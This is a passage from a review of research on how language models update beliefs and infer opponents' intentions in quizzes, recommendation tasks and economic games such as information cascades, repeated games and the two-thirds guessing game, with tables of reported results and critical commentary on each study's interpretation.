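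Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to answer quiz and arithmetic questions and give their confidence in each answer, with and without a passage to read. Helpful passages raised confidence, as they should, but irrelevant ones often lowered it when they should have made no difference. On science questions, irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.85 to 0.71 and GPT-4o's from 0.93 to 0.86. When the passage contained the correct evidence and sentences contradicting about half of it, both models were nearly as confident as with the correct evidence alone.

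This is weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than it appears. A model could change its answer after reading a passage, in which case its confidence before and after concerns different claims. An irrelevant passage may also carry some information in a quiz, where readers expect the text they receive to matter. But the results show that GPT-4o, which handled urn problems almost perfectly, had more trouble when it had to judge how strong a piece of evidence was.

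### Do beliefs drift in a predictable direction?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the martingale property to the beliefs that models express while they reason. They recorded a belief before and after each step of reasoning, across many questions, and fitted a straight line:

revision = M × prior belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian it is zero on average, because the prior does not predict the direction of the revision. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, two beliefs that start 0.40 apart are 0.44 apart after one step and 0.64 after five.

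He and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a conference should accept it. The prompts told the model to think critically, told it to hold on to its first view, or added no instruction. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed on a scale from 0 to 1.

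When a single model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt, and significantly so in 48. It averaged 0.10 for the contested opinions, 0.09 for the papers and 0.04 for the forecasts. On forecasts without extra instructions, the slope was almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and 0.08 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Prompts made little difference overall. The average slope was 0.072 with the critical-thinking prompt, 0.075 without instructions and 0.082 with the prompt to hold on to the first view. The only three negative slopes came from that last prompt, in the paper task, although it was meant to produce positive ones. He and colleagues also had copies of a model debate each other. They found no significant entrenchment in forecasting, but all 18 slopes in the paper task were positive.

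A positive slope can come from an overly cautious prior rather than from stubbornness. Suppose a model starts at 0.6 on claims that are true 80% of the time, and at 0.4 on claims that are true 20% of the time. Good evidence will push the first group up and the second down, so the slope will be positive even if every update is correct. The forecasts provide some evidence against this explanation, because good updates from a cautious prior should make predictions more accurate. He and colleagues found that forecasts were worse in the set-ups where slopes were further from zero. At a slope of about 0.04, they were worse than giving every event a probability of one half.

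Some of the drift may also come only from presentation. A model may state a view mildly at first and then defend it more firmly, so a reader who scores each step would record a rising belief even if the model's belief had not changed.

### Overreaction to new data

He and colleagues studied reasoning without new outside information. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (September 2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues gave models new data in every round. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, molecule or chemical reaction, saw the results, and chose again. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best combination.

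Akke and colleagues first corrected a flaw in the Martingale Score. Errors in measuring beliefs make a rational reasoner appear to overreact to evidence. Suppose a reasoner always believes 0.5, but the judge sometimes misreads this as 0.6 or 0.4. A reading of 0.6 will usually be followed by a lower one, and a reading of 0.4 by a higher one, so the slope is negative even though the belief never changed. Because these errors lower the slope, they cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, which may even be underestimates.

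After the correction, the slopes in the new experiments were still negative. The models overreacted to incoming data whether the prompt used the real chemical names, replaced them with neutral labels or removed the chemistry. A second measure, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, also showed overreaction. Beliefs moved most after the first batch and were better calibrated later. Overconfident initial beliefs might partly explain this pattern, since even a perfect updater would retreat from them on average.

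The two studies are compatible, since a model might become more confident in a view without new evidence and then abandon that view too quickly when data arrive. But the studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has yet shown both tendencies in the same model under comparable conditions.

The experiments of Akke and colleagues resemble games in that the model's own choices determined what it would learn next. 92% of the models' reasoning texts included a stated aim to explore, but the models mostly picked candidates close to those they had already tried. When the models had no statistical tool to guide them, this stated aim was at best weakly related to how new their choices were. A player who behaves like this in a repeated game may never find out how her opponent would respond to an unfamiliar move.

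### Learning what someone wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) tests whether models can infer a person's preferences from her choices. A simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Her preferences are hidden from the model and come from a list of 624 possibilities. In each of five rounds, the model recommends a flight and then sees which one the user chose. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

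There are only 624 possible users, so the ideal answer can be computed exactly. A "Bayesian Assistant" starts with equal probabilities for each possible user and updates them after every choice. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
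| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Humans | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Neither step-by-step reasoning nor increasing the number of rounds from five to 30 helped much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That assumption could be a prior rather than a failure to update, since the models weren't told that all 624 users were equally likely. But a model with a reasonable prior would abandon the assumption as the user kept choosing expensive flights. A model that is no more accurate after five rounds than after one has learned almost nothing useful about the user's preferences.

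Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models in two ways. In "oracle teaching", the model learned to imitate an assistant that always chose the right flight. In "Bayesian teaching", it learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. Bayesian teaching worked better for all three models. After five rounds, Gemma 2 9B reached 61% accuracy with oracle teaching and 76% with Bayesian teaching. Llama 3 8B reached 62% and 75%, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 53% and 68%.

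This makes sense given what a model can learn from each example. In the first rounds, nobody could work out the oracle's answer from the information given, so a model that imitates the oracle has to associate the evidence with answers that the evidence does not support. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on information the model has also seen. The trained models agreed with the Bayesian Assistant about 80% of the time.

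The improvement carried over to variations of the flight task, to hotel recommendations and to shopping for real products online, where a full Bayesian solution would be difficult to write down. So the models had learned more than flight preferences, and the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of these networks, even small ones. But all of these tasks involve recommending something to a user with stable tastes, so it remains open whether the training would help with a different kind of inference.

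### Wrong beliefs or wrong choices?

A bad recommendation can come from a wrong belief about the user or from a poor choice given the right belief. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) separated the two in newer models by asking for a probability in one conversation and for a decision with stated costs in another.

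Suppose the true probability of an outcome is 0.8, a false alarm carries a loss of 7 and a missed case a loss of 3. The expected loss is 0.2 × 7, or 1.4, from raising the alarm and 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, from staying silent, so the model should raise the alarm. If it reports a probability of 0.6 and stays silent, its choice is the best response to its stated belief, so Sun and colleagues count all of the extra loss of 1.0 as belief loss. If it reports 0.8 and stays silent, its belief is correct and the extra loss counts as a choice error. If it reports 0.6 but raises the alarm, the belief loss is 1.0 and the choice error is −1.0, because its action was better than the best response to its stated belief.

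The models estimated the probability from a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning effort) and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (all high effort) made no errors that led to a loss. The next table gives the average losses with five features, on a scale where 1 is the loss from the worst possible mistake.

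| | Total loss | Belief loss | Choice error | Total loss by exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.113 |

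The last column matters most for interpreting the belief losses. Sun and colleagues generated the data so that only the number of features present affected the outcome, but they did not tell the models this. A model could also look only at past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. The three models that used reasoning made almost no errors by that standard, so their apparent mistakes came mostly from a different assumption about how the data arose. This assumption was not ideal, because it led them to use only a fraction of the relevant cases. With two of five features present, for example, about 5 of the 50 cases with that number of features would match exactly. But the choice between the two assumptions is a choice of prior, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

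Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had more trouble making decisions than forming beliefs. Even when Sun and colleagues told it the probability, its decisions were consistent with that probability only 87–90% of the time. With medium reasoning, it chose reliably. Researchers who switch reasoning off in a game experiment could therefore mistake a model's difficulty with weighing consequences for a strange belief about its opponent.

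Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, either to state accurate probabilities or to make good decisions. In a weather-forecasting task, rewarding accurate probabilities cut the model's belief loss by 0.125 but its total loss by only 0.024 when it made decisions in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions cut the total loss by 0.184 but the belief loss by only 0.020, so the model learned to act better with little improvement in its stated probabilities. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a model can report an accurate posterior, and an inaccurate reported posterior does not show that the model will play badly.

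### From urns to opponents

An urn's composition determines how likely each ball is to be drawn, but the probability of an opponent's move depends on what the player assumes about the opponent. In the A-or-B game, suppose Rowena sees Colin choose B, and that she considered two kinds of opponent equally likely: one who expects her to choose A and therefore chooses B 10% of the time, and one who expects her to choose B and does so himself 90% of the time. His move raises her probability that he is the second kind from 0.5 to 0.9. If she instead thinks he ignores the payoffs and picks at random, she learns nothing from his move about what he expects. Both conclusions follow from Bayes' rule, so a model that solves every urn problem could still reach either one, depending on what it assumes about Colin's rationality.

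The simulated traveller comes closer to an opponent, since the model has to infer her goals from her choices. But she picks the flight she likes best and gains nothing by misleading the model. A poker player, by contrast, may bet heavily to make others think her cards are good. To interpret the bet, the others have to estimate how often she would make it with bad cards, which depends partly on how she expects them to react.

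Single-player tests still help to interpret results from games. If GPT-3.5 plays badly against an opponent it has watched for many rounds, its difficulty with urn problems is one possible explanation. Errors in simple arithmetic are a less likely explanation if GPT-5.5 with reasoning plays badly in the same situation, so the experimenter has more reason to examine what the model assumed about the other player.

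## Experiments on learning from other players' moves and messages

To learn from another player's move, an observer has to assume something about what that player knows, wants and believes.

Economists study how people learn from other players' moves with a queue of players who each choose A or B. One option is correct, and both are equally likely at the start. Each player gets a private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, sees earlier players' choices but not their signals, and wins a prize for choosing correctly. Suppose the first two players chose A and the third player's signal points to B.

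If both earlier choices revealed A signals, each doubles the odds of A, and the third player's own B signal halves them. The posterior odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, so A has a probability of two-thirds and she should choose it despite her own signal.

This calculation depends on how the others chose. The first player had only her own signal. The second had also seen the first choice, so a B signal would have left him with balanced evidence. His choice of A reveals an A signal only if he would have followed his own signal when the evidence was balanced.

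| How the first two players chose | Likelihood ratio of their two choices | Third player's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Both rational, second follows his signal if the evidence balances | 4 | 0.67 |
| Both rational, second tosses a coin if the evidence balances | 2.5 | 0.56 |
| First rational, second copies her | 2 | 0.50 |
| Both choose at random | 1 | 0.33 |

In the first case, the third player chooses A whatever her signal says. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines this as an information cascade, in which the best action no longer depends on private information. The fourth player learns nothing from her choice, so he and everyone after him are in the same position. Ten choices of A in a row therefore provide only as much evidence as the first two, odds of 4 to 1. An observer who counted them as ten separate signals would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1. Even if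 everyone is rational, one cascade in five settles on the wrong option.

People in such experiments tend to make the opposite mistake. They follow their own signals more often than they should, given how others actually behave, according to a 2010 meta-study by Georg Weizsäcker summarised in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026).

### Models that trust their own signals

Arghal, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering the Herd*, found a similar tendency in language models. Their agents decided whether to buy a car after seeing earlier buyers' decisions and a private message of known accuracy. The agents reacted too little to messages that agreed with their prior beliefs and too much to messages that contradicted them. They therefore needed a stronger public consensus than a Bayesian would before ignoring their own information.

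In the queue, the third player starts with a probability of 0.8 that A is correct and should drop to 0.67 after a B signal. If she overreacts and drops below 0.5, she chooses B. That makes her choice worse, but it reveals her signal to everyone behind her, who would otherwise learn nothing from her.

Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models in a trading experiment that other researchers had run with financial professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their private signals 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

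In this experiment, unlike in the queue, traders should follow their own signals, because the price already includes what earlier trades revealed. Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and signals are right 70% of the time. After two purchases that reveal good signals, the price is about 84. A trader with a bad signal values the asset at 70, so she should sell. A model that always follows its own signal would look rational here but make mistakes in the queue. The trading result therefore doesn't show that the models worked out what the earlier trades meant.

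### Songs without a right answer

A larger experiment found that models follow the crowd more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, a study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and several small Gemma 3 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

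Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate "worlds" for each model. In one, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others. In eight, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had already received. The last eight also listed the songs in order of popularity. Because all worlds began with the same songs and no recommendations, differences between them show how much depended on early choices.

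The counts changed every model's recommendations. When the counts appeared in random order, the models' recommendations moved on average about nine times as far from the independent ones as people's downloads did. When the songs were ranked, they moved four times as far on average, though GPT-5's moved about as far as people's downloads did and Gemma 3 4B's more than eight times as far. In the human data, popularity moved back towards the independent ranking during the second half of the experiment in 15 of 16 worlds. The models showed no consistent correction, and with ranked songs their average change was close to zero.

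The comparison with people is only rough, because the humans listened to music and chose how many songs to sample, while the models read lyrics and always sampled four.

It is hard to say whether following the crowd was an error, because no song was objectively best and the agents had no reward for choosing well. At the first stage it was partly a sound inference, because an agent could read only four of the 48 songs and every recommendation came from an agent who had read the lyrics. But a song's recommendation count also depends on how many agents read it, which the display did not show. If 100 agents read one song and 50 recommend it, while 10 read another and 9 recommend it, the first has the higher count but the second has the higher approval rate. An agent who treats counts as a direct measure of quality makes the same mistake as the observer who counts ten signals in a cascade.

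An agent that has read the lyrics should give less weight to other agents' opinions, unless it takes "recommend" to mean predicting what others will like. The lack of self-correction doesn't prove irrationality either, since a cascade of rational players doesn't correct itself. The experiment shows that the models were easily influenced, but not whether their inferences were sound.

More capable models were less easily influenced. With ranked songs, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its distance from the independent recommendations was −0.85. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports the opposite trend for agents that judge applications one after another. Small models agreed with each other about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed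 more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. However, if the agents in a chain run on the same model, they may agree because each would have reached the same verdict alone, right or wrong.

How a model learns others' opinions also affects herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisited an experiment in which a single agent read a tally of its peers' supposed answers. When agents instead heard one another's views in a round-table discussion, herding shrank, and in some set-ups it disappeared. The tallies in the song experiment came from real choices by other agents, but the models still read them as numbers in a prompt.

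### Opponents who follow a pattern

In a repeated game, a player can learn from an opponent's earlier moves and adjust her play in the next round. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) is an early benchmark of GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B.

One of their games was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but have different favourites. A player gets 10 points if both choose her favourite, 7 if both choose the other player's, and nothing if they choose differently. GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that alternated between the options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the two matched in half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. Matching the program in every round would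 have earned it 85.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, even though its own choices had not reflected the pattern. When it read the same game as an outside observer, it predicted correctly from round 3. They then asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. It began to alternate in round 5, and the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched rose from 50% to 80%.

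So GPT-4 could learn the pattern, but did not use it unless the prompt made it state a prediction first. A player might also insist on her favourite option, hoping the other will give in, but this makes less sense with each round that the other keeps alternating. In a further experiment with 195 people playing the same game, asking GPT-4 to predict first increased coordination and the human players' scores.

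The Prisoner's Dilemma was less informative. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. When the number of rounds is known, defecting against such a program earns more whatever GPT-4 has learned, so this isn't clear evidence of a failure to update. GPT-4 also defected throughout when the prompt told it exactly what the program would do.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared six newer models with people in rock-paper-scissors. Each model played three 50-round games against each of two bots. The "repeat" bot repeated its move after a win, and after a loss switched to the move that beats the one it had just played. The "switch" bot repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move that its last one beats, for example from rock to scissors. Both bots followed their rule 80% of the time after a win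 or a loss and chose at random after a tie. The table shows average wins minus losses.

| | Against the repeat bot | Against the switch bot |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |

With three games per bot, a player who chose at random could easily finish three or four wins above or below zero, so the small differences may be due to chance. But DeepSeek R1's losses are too large to be bad luck. A player who knew either bot's rule would finish about 30 wins ahead.

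After a loss, many models chose the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one, and this habit explains much of the pattern. For example, a model that lost with scissors against rock would play paper next. Paper usually beats the repeat bot, which tends to play rock again, but loses to the switch bot, which tends to move to scissors. Zheng and colleagues found that the models hardly changed this habit between the two bots, so their success against the repeat bot is poor evidence that they had learned its rule. People adapted more, although they too stayed far below what was possible.

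In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Zheng and colleagues varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. With the payoffs they used, cooperation in every round can be an equilibrium only if that chance is at least 54%. People cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was 50% and 38% when it was 75%. The models' average hardly changed, at 33%, 38% and 38%. Within that average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cooperated in all three conditions, while o1 and DeepSeek R1 almost never did.

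### Do models revise their beliefs between rounds?

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models choose a depth of reasoning based on the type of game and keep it, without revising their beliefs as they play. Teo tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, in 360 combinations: six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, five levels of randomness, two levels of numerical precision, versions with and without instruction training, and three ways of framing the game.

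The main evidence comes from a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains from contributions but each player earns more by keeping her tokens. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

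Teo also told the models what the others contributed on average and asked how much they would contribute. The 32B model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, much like people who cooperate conditionally. That model could therefore respond to others' behaviour, and Teo concludes that the models failed to update this response during play.

But steady contributions do not show that the models failed to update their beliefs. Each group consisted of copies of the same model. If the others contribute 10 tokens in every round, a player who updates correctly will keep expecting 10. If she contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 for each token she expects from the average player, she will contribute 10 every round. People's contributions fall partly because some players contribute less than others and the rest react. A more direct test would change the other players'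 behaviour halfway through and ask the model before each round what it expects.

The study does show that these copies did not reproduce the human decline. It provides little evidence about newer models, because Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024 and the largest version tested had only 32 billion parameters.

### Messages from someone with a motive

A message can be true and still mislead, because the sender chose it. Suppose a prosecutor has two independent pieces of evidence, each of which points to the right verdict two-thirds of the time, and shows the court one of them. If she picks at random, an incriminating item has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of guilt. If she shows an incriminating item whenever she has one, the court will see one with probability 8/9 if the defendant is guilty and 5/9 if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.6. Starting from an even prior, the court should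 then raise its probability of guilt to 0.62, but a court that ignores her motive will raise it to 0.67 and convict too readily.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built persuasion games from historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, played the court. They received the evidence in three rounds and decided after each one whether to convict. The prosecutor's moves followed a fixed script that eventually revealed all the evidence, so the experiment mainly tested how the models combined evidence, and much less whether they allowed for a prosecutor who hides some of it.

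Cheng and colleagues compared the models' stated beliefs with approximate Bayesian posteriors in trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. Large models' beliefs correlated moderately with these posteriors, and small models' beliefs correlated less. The posteriors relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was. Two Bayesians can disagree about how strong a piece of testimony is, so a moderate correlation does not necessarily mean that the models updated badly.

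The order of the evidence provides a test that doesn't depend on those ratings. After seeing all the evidence, a Bayesian who knows that the order carries no information should reach the same belief whatever the order. Cheng and colleagues report that the models convicted more often when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. They interpret this as a tendency to stick with early impressions.

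Only the decisions after the last round can confirm this. In the first round, GPT-5 with Bayesian instructions convicted in 87% of cases when the incriminating evidence came first and 22% when it came last, but it had seen different evidence in the two versions by then. Cheng and colleagues also point out that convictions fell sharply when weaker evidence followed strong evidence, but a Bayesian's belief would fall too if the later evidence favoured the defence.

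In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used DeepSeek R1 as a sender that wrote its own arguments to win support for contested claims. Three small models stated their positions on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The table shows how far their positions moved towards the sender's on average.

| Receiver | One round | Three rounds |
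|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |

These shifts can be consistent with the martingale property, under which a receiver who expects one-sided arguments should not, on average, find them convincing. The property applies to beliefs, and a sender can shift a Bayesian's average action without shifting her average belief. Suppose a judge gives guilt a probability of 0.3 and convicts only at 0.5 or above. Without further evidence, she never convicts. A prosecutor commits to a test that reports "guilty" for all guilty defendants and three-sevenths of innocent ones. The test reports "guilty" 60% of the time, and each such report raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5, so she convicts. The other 40% of reports lower it to 0. Her average belief is still 0.3, but her conviction rate has risen from 0 to 60%.

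A position on a seven-point scale is partly a belief and partly an action, so we cannot tell from the average shifts whether the receivers allowed for DeepSeek R1's motive. The receivers also differed widely, which could reflect different priors as well as different degrees of gullibility. A cleaner test would give a model the same argument twice, once from an advocate who chose it from many and once from a neutral source who picked it at random, and check whether the model moves less for the advocate, as a Bayesian would.

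## What models assume about the rationality of other players

To interpret an opponent's move or message, a player needs some idea of how carefully the opponent reasons, especially in a game played only once, where there are no earlier moves to go by. If rationality were common knowledge, she could assume that everyone reasons without limit, but most people don't. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, people rarely start at the equilibrium of 0, so a player who reasons all the way to 0 can lose to one who stops early.

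Playing well therefore takes both the ability to reason through many steps and the ability to judge how many steps the others will take. A player can have either ability without the other, and researchers often can't tell from her chosen number alone which one she lacks.

### Three ways to describe limited reasoning

Economists have several ways to describe play without common knowledge of rationality. A level-k player believes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than she does:

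action at level k = best response to the action at level k − 1

The sequence starts from a level-0 player, who does not reason strategically. In the two-thirds game, a level-0 average of 50 leads to answers of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 for levels 1 to 3. Every player above level 0 is rational, but if two level-3 players meet, each wrongly believes the other is a level-2 player.

A cognitive hierarchy player also thinks that she reasons further than everyone else, but she expects a mixture of lower types. If she takes k steps, she believes that another player takes j steps, for any j below k, with probability

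P(j) = (τʲ / j!) / (sum of τᵐ / m! for m = 0 to k − 1)

Here τ is the average number of steps in the whole population. The formula is a Poisson distribution, cut off just below the player's own number of steps. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Lee and Kader, 2024) gives 1.5 as a typical value of τ for people. At that value, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one, so she predicts an average of 40 and answers 26.7. A three-step player answers 23.9. Level-k answers keep falling towards 0 as the number of steps rises, but no player in this model goes below about 22, because she still expects most of the others to take few steps.

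Both descriptions assume that players carry out their best responses without error. A quantal response allows for noise:

P(action) = exp(λ × its expected payoff) / (sum of exp(λ × expected payoff) over all actions)

The number λ measures precision. In the A-or-B game, Rowena expects 1 point from A and 0.5 from B if she thinks Colin is equally likely to choose either. She chooses A half the time if λ is 0, 73% of the time if it is 2, and 99% of the time if it is 10. In a quantal response equilibrium, players can expect others to make mistakes, but their beliefs about how often this happens must be correct.

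### Guesses against people and against AIs

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested whether language models adjust to the kind of opponent they face. In October 2025, 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the two-thirds game. The prompt described their opponents as humans, as "other AI models" or as "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 trials.

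Kim classified 21 of the 28 models as adjusting to the opponent. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of them had a median of 0 against AIs, while the other nine lowered their guesses but stayed above 0. The table shows median guesses for some of the models.

| | Humans | "Other AI models" | "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
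| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The seven remaining models were mostly older or smaller. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a borderline case, guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans, but Kim excluded it because its median guess was half a point higher against models "like you" than against "other" models.

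Kim interprets the adjustment as self-awareness and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans. The models' beliefs about their opponents explain most of the data more simply, without assuming that the models have any view of themselves. A player who has read that people tend to answer between 22 and 33 and expects AIs to answer 0 should guess about 20 against people and 0 against AIs.

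Only the comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" bears on self-awareness, and there the median gap is zero. The average gap between the models' medians is 1.15 points, compared with 15.6 points between humans and other AIs. Kim points out that a model already at 0 cannot go lower, so the game cannot measure a further adjustment in the twelve models that reached it. The other nine all guessed lower against models like themselves, by 0.25 to 5 points. (Kim's text counts eight such models, but the full results show nine.)

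The phrase "like you" therefore seems to have had a small effect. But "AI models" can mean anything from an old chatbot to a system stronger than the player, and "like you" narrows the range. A model that has learned from its training that it is fairly capable would expect stronger opponents after reading "like you". This is a kind of self-knowledge, but it doesn't require the model to examine its own reasoning, which is what Kim means by self-awareness.

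The exact wording of the prompts is also uncertain. Kim's methods section gives them as above, but the results section quotes them as "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you". If the prompts did include the word "advanced", they supplied part of the belief that the experiment was meant to reveal.

A guess of 20 is sensible against people. It is the best response to an average of 30, and it is close to the answer of a cognitive hierarchy player who takes many steps. Against AIs, a guess of 0 may be too low, depending on which models are in the group. If one copy of each of the 28 models had played in a single group, each giving its average guess against "other AI models", the group's average would have been 8.6 and the target 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 5, would have beaten GPT-5 and o1, which were at or near 0. In a group of only the twelve models that usually answered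 0, the target would have been about 1.

People make the same adjustment. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a version of this game against other people and against language models in a laboratory experiment. Teo (2026) reports in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that they chose significantly lower numbers against the language models. They presumably expected language models to play closer to the equilibrium, and their choices don't show that they saw themselves as language models. The same expectation about how language models play would explain Kim's main result.

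Teo also argues that language models reproduce the textbook solutions of famous games, without people's systematic deviations. Kim's data are evidence against a simple version of this claim. In the two-thirds game, one of the most famous, the same models gave the textbook answer when playing against AIs but answered about 20 when playing against people.

### Estimating depth from choices

Kim compared each model's guesses with one another. Other researchers have tried to measure how many steps of reasoning a model takes. In December 2024, Lee and Kader reported tests of six models. They first gave each model the other players' numbers and asked for a best response. They then collected 100 answers from each model in an eleven-player two-thirds game and fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to those answers.

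| | Estimated average steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.9 |
| o1-preview | 4.4 |

GPT-3.5 found the best response only 8% of the time even when it knew all the other numbers, so its score is weak evidence of what it believed. The other five models could find the best response.

In the money-request game, two players each pick a number from 11 to 20 and receive that amount, and a player who picks exactly one less than the other receives 20 extra. A level-0 player picks 20, a level-1 player picks 19, a level-2 player picks 18, and so on. All six models could find the best response to a known number. But the highest estimate of their reasoning was only about one step, for o1-preview, while people averaged more than three, although o1-preview had exceeded the human average in a different game.

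Lee and Kader describe the lower estimates as weaker strategic reasoning, but 19 is the right choice for a player who thinks the other will take 20. The estimate therefore does not show whether a model is unable to think further or expects a naive opponent.

A two-player version of the two-thirds game separates these explanations better. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 never loses. A player who thinks her opponent might choose any number should therefore choose 0, regardless of how deeply the opponent reasons. o1-preview played almost exactly like a fully rational player. Lee and Kader estimated only about one step of reasoning for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that these models missed the argument for choosing 0, whatever they believed about the opponent.

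Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, combined steps with noise. In their "truncated quantal response" model, the number of steps again follows a Poisson distribution with average τ, but a player who takes k steps chooses with precision

λₖ = γ × k

Players who reason further therefore make fewer errors. The factor γ lets the influence of payoffs differ from game to game. Jia and colleagues estimated τ for 22 models in 13 game settings, with 30 plays of each game.

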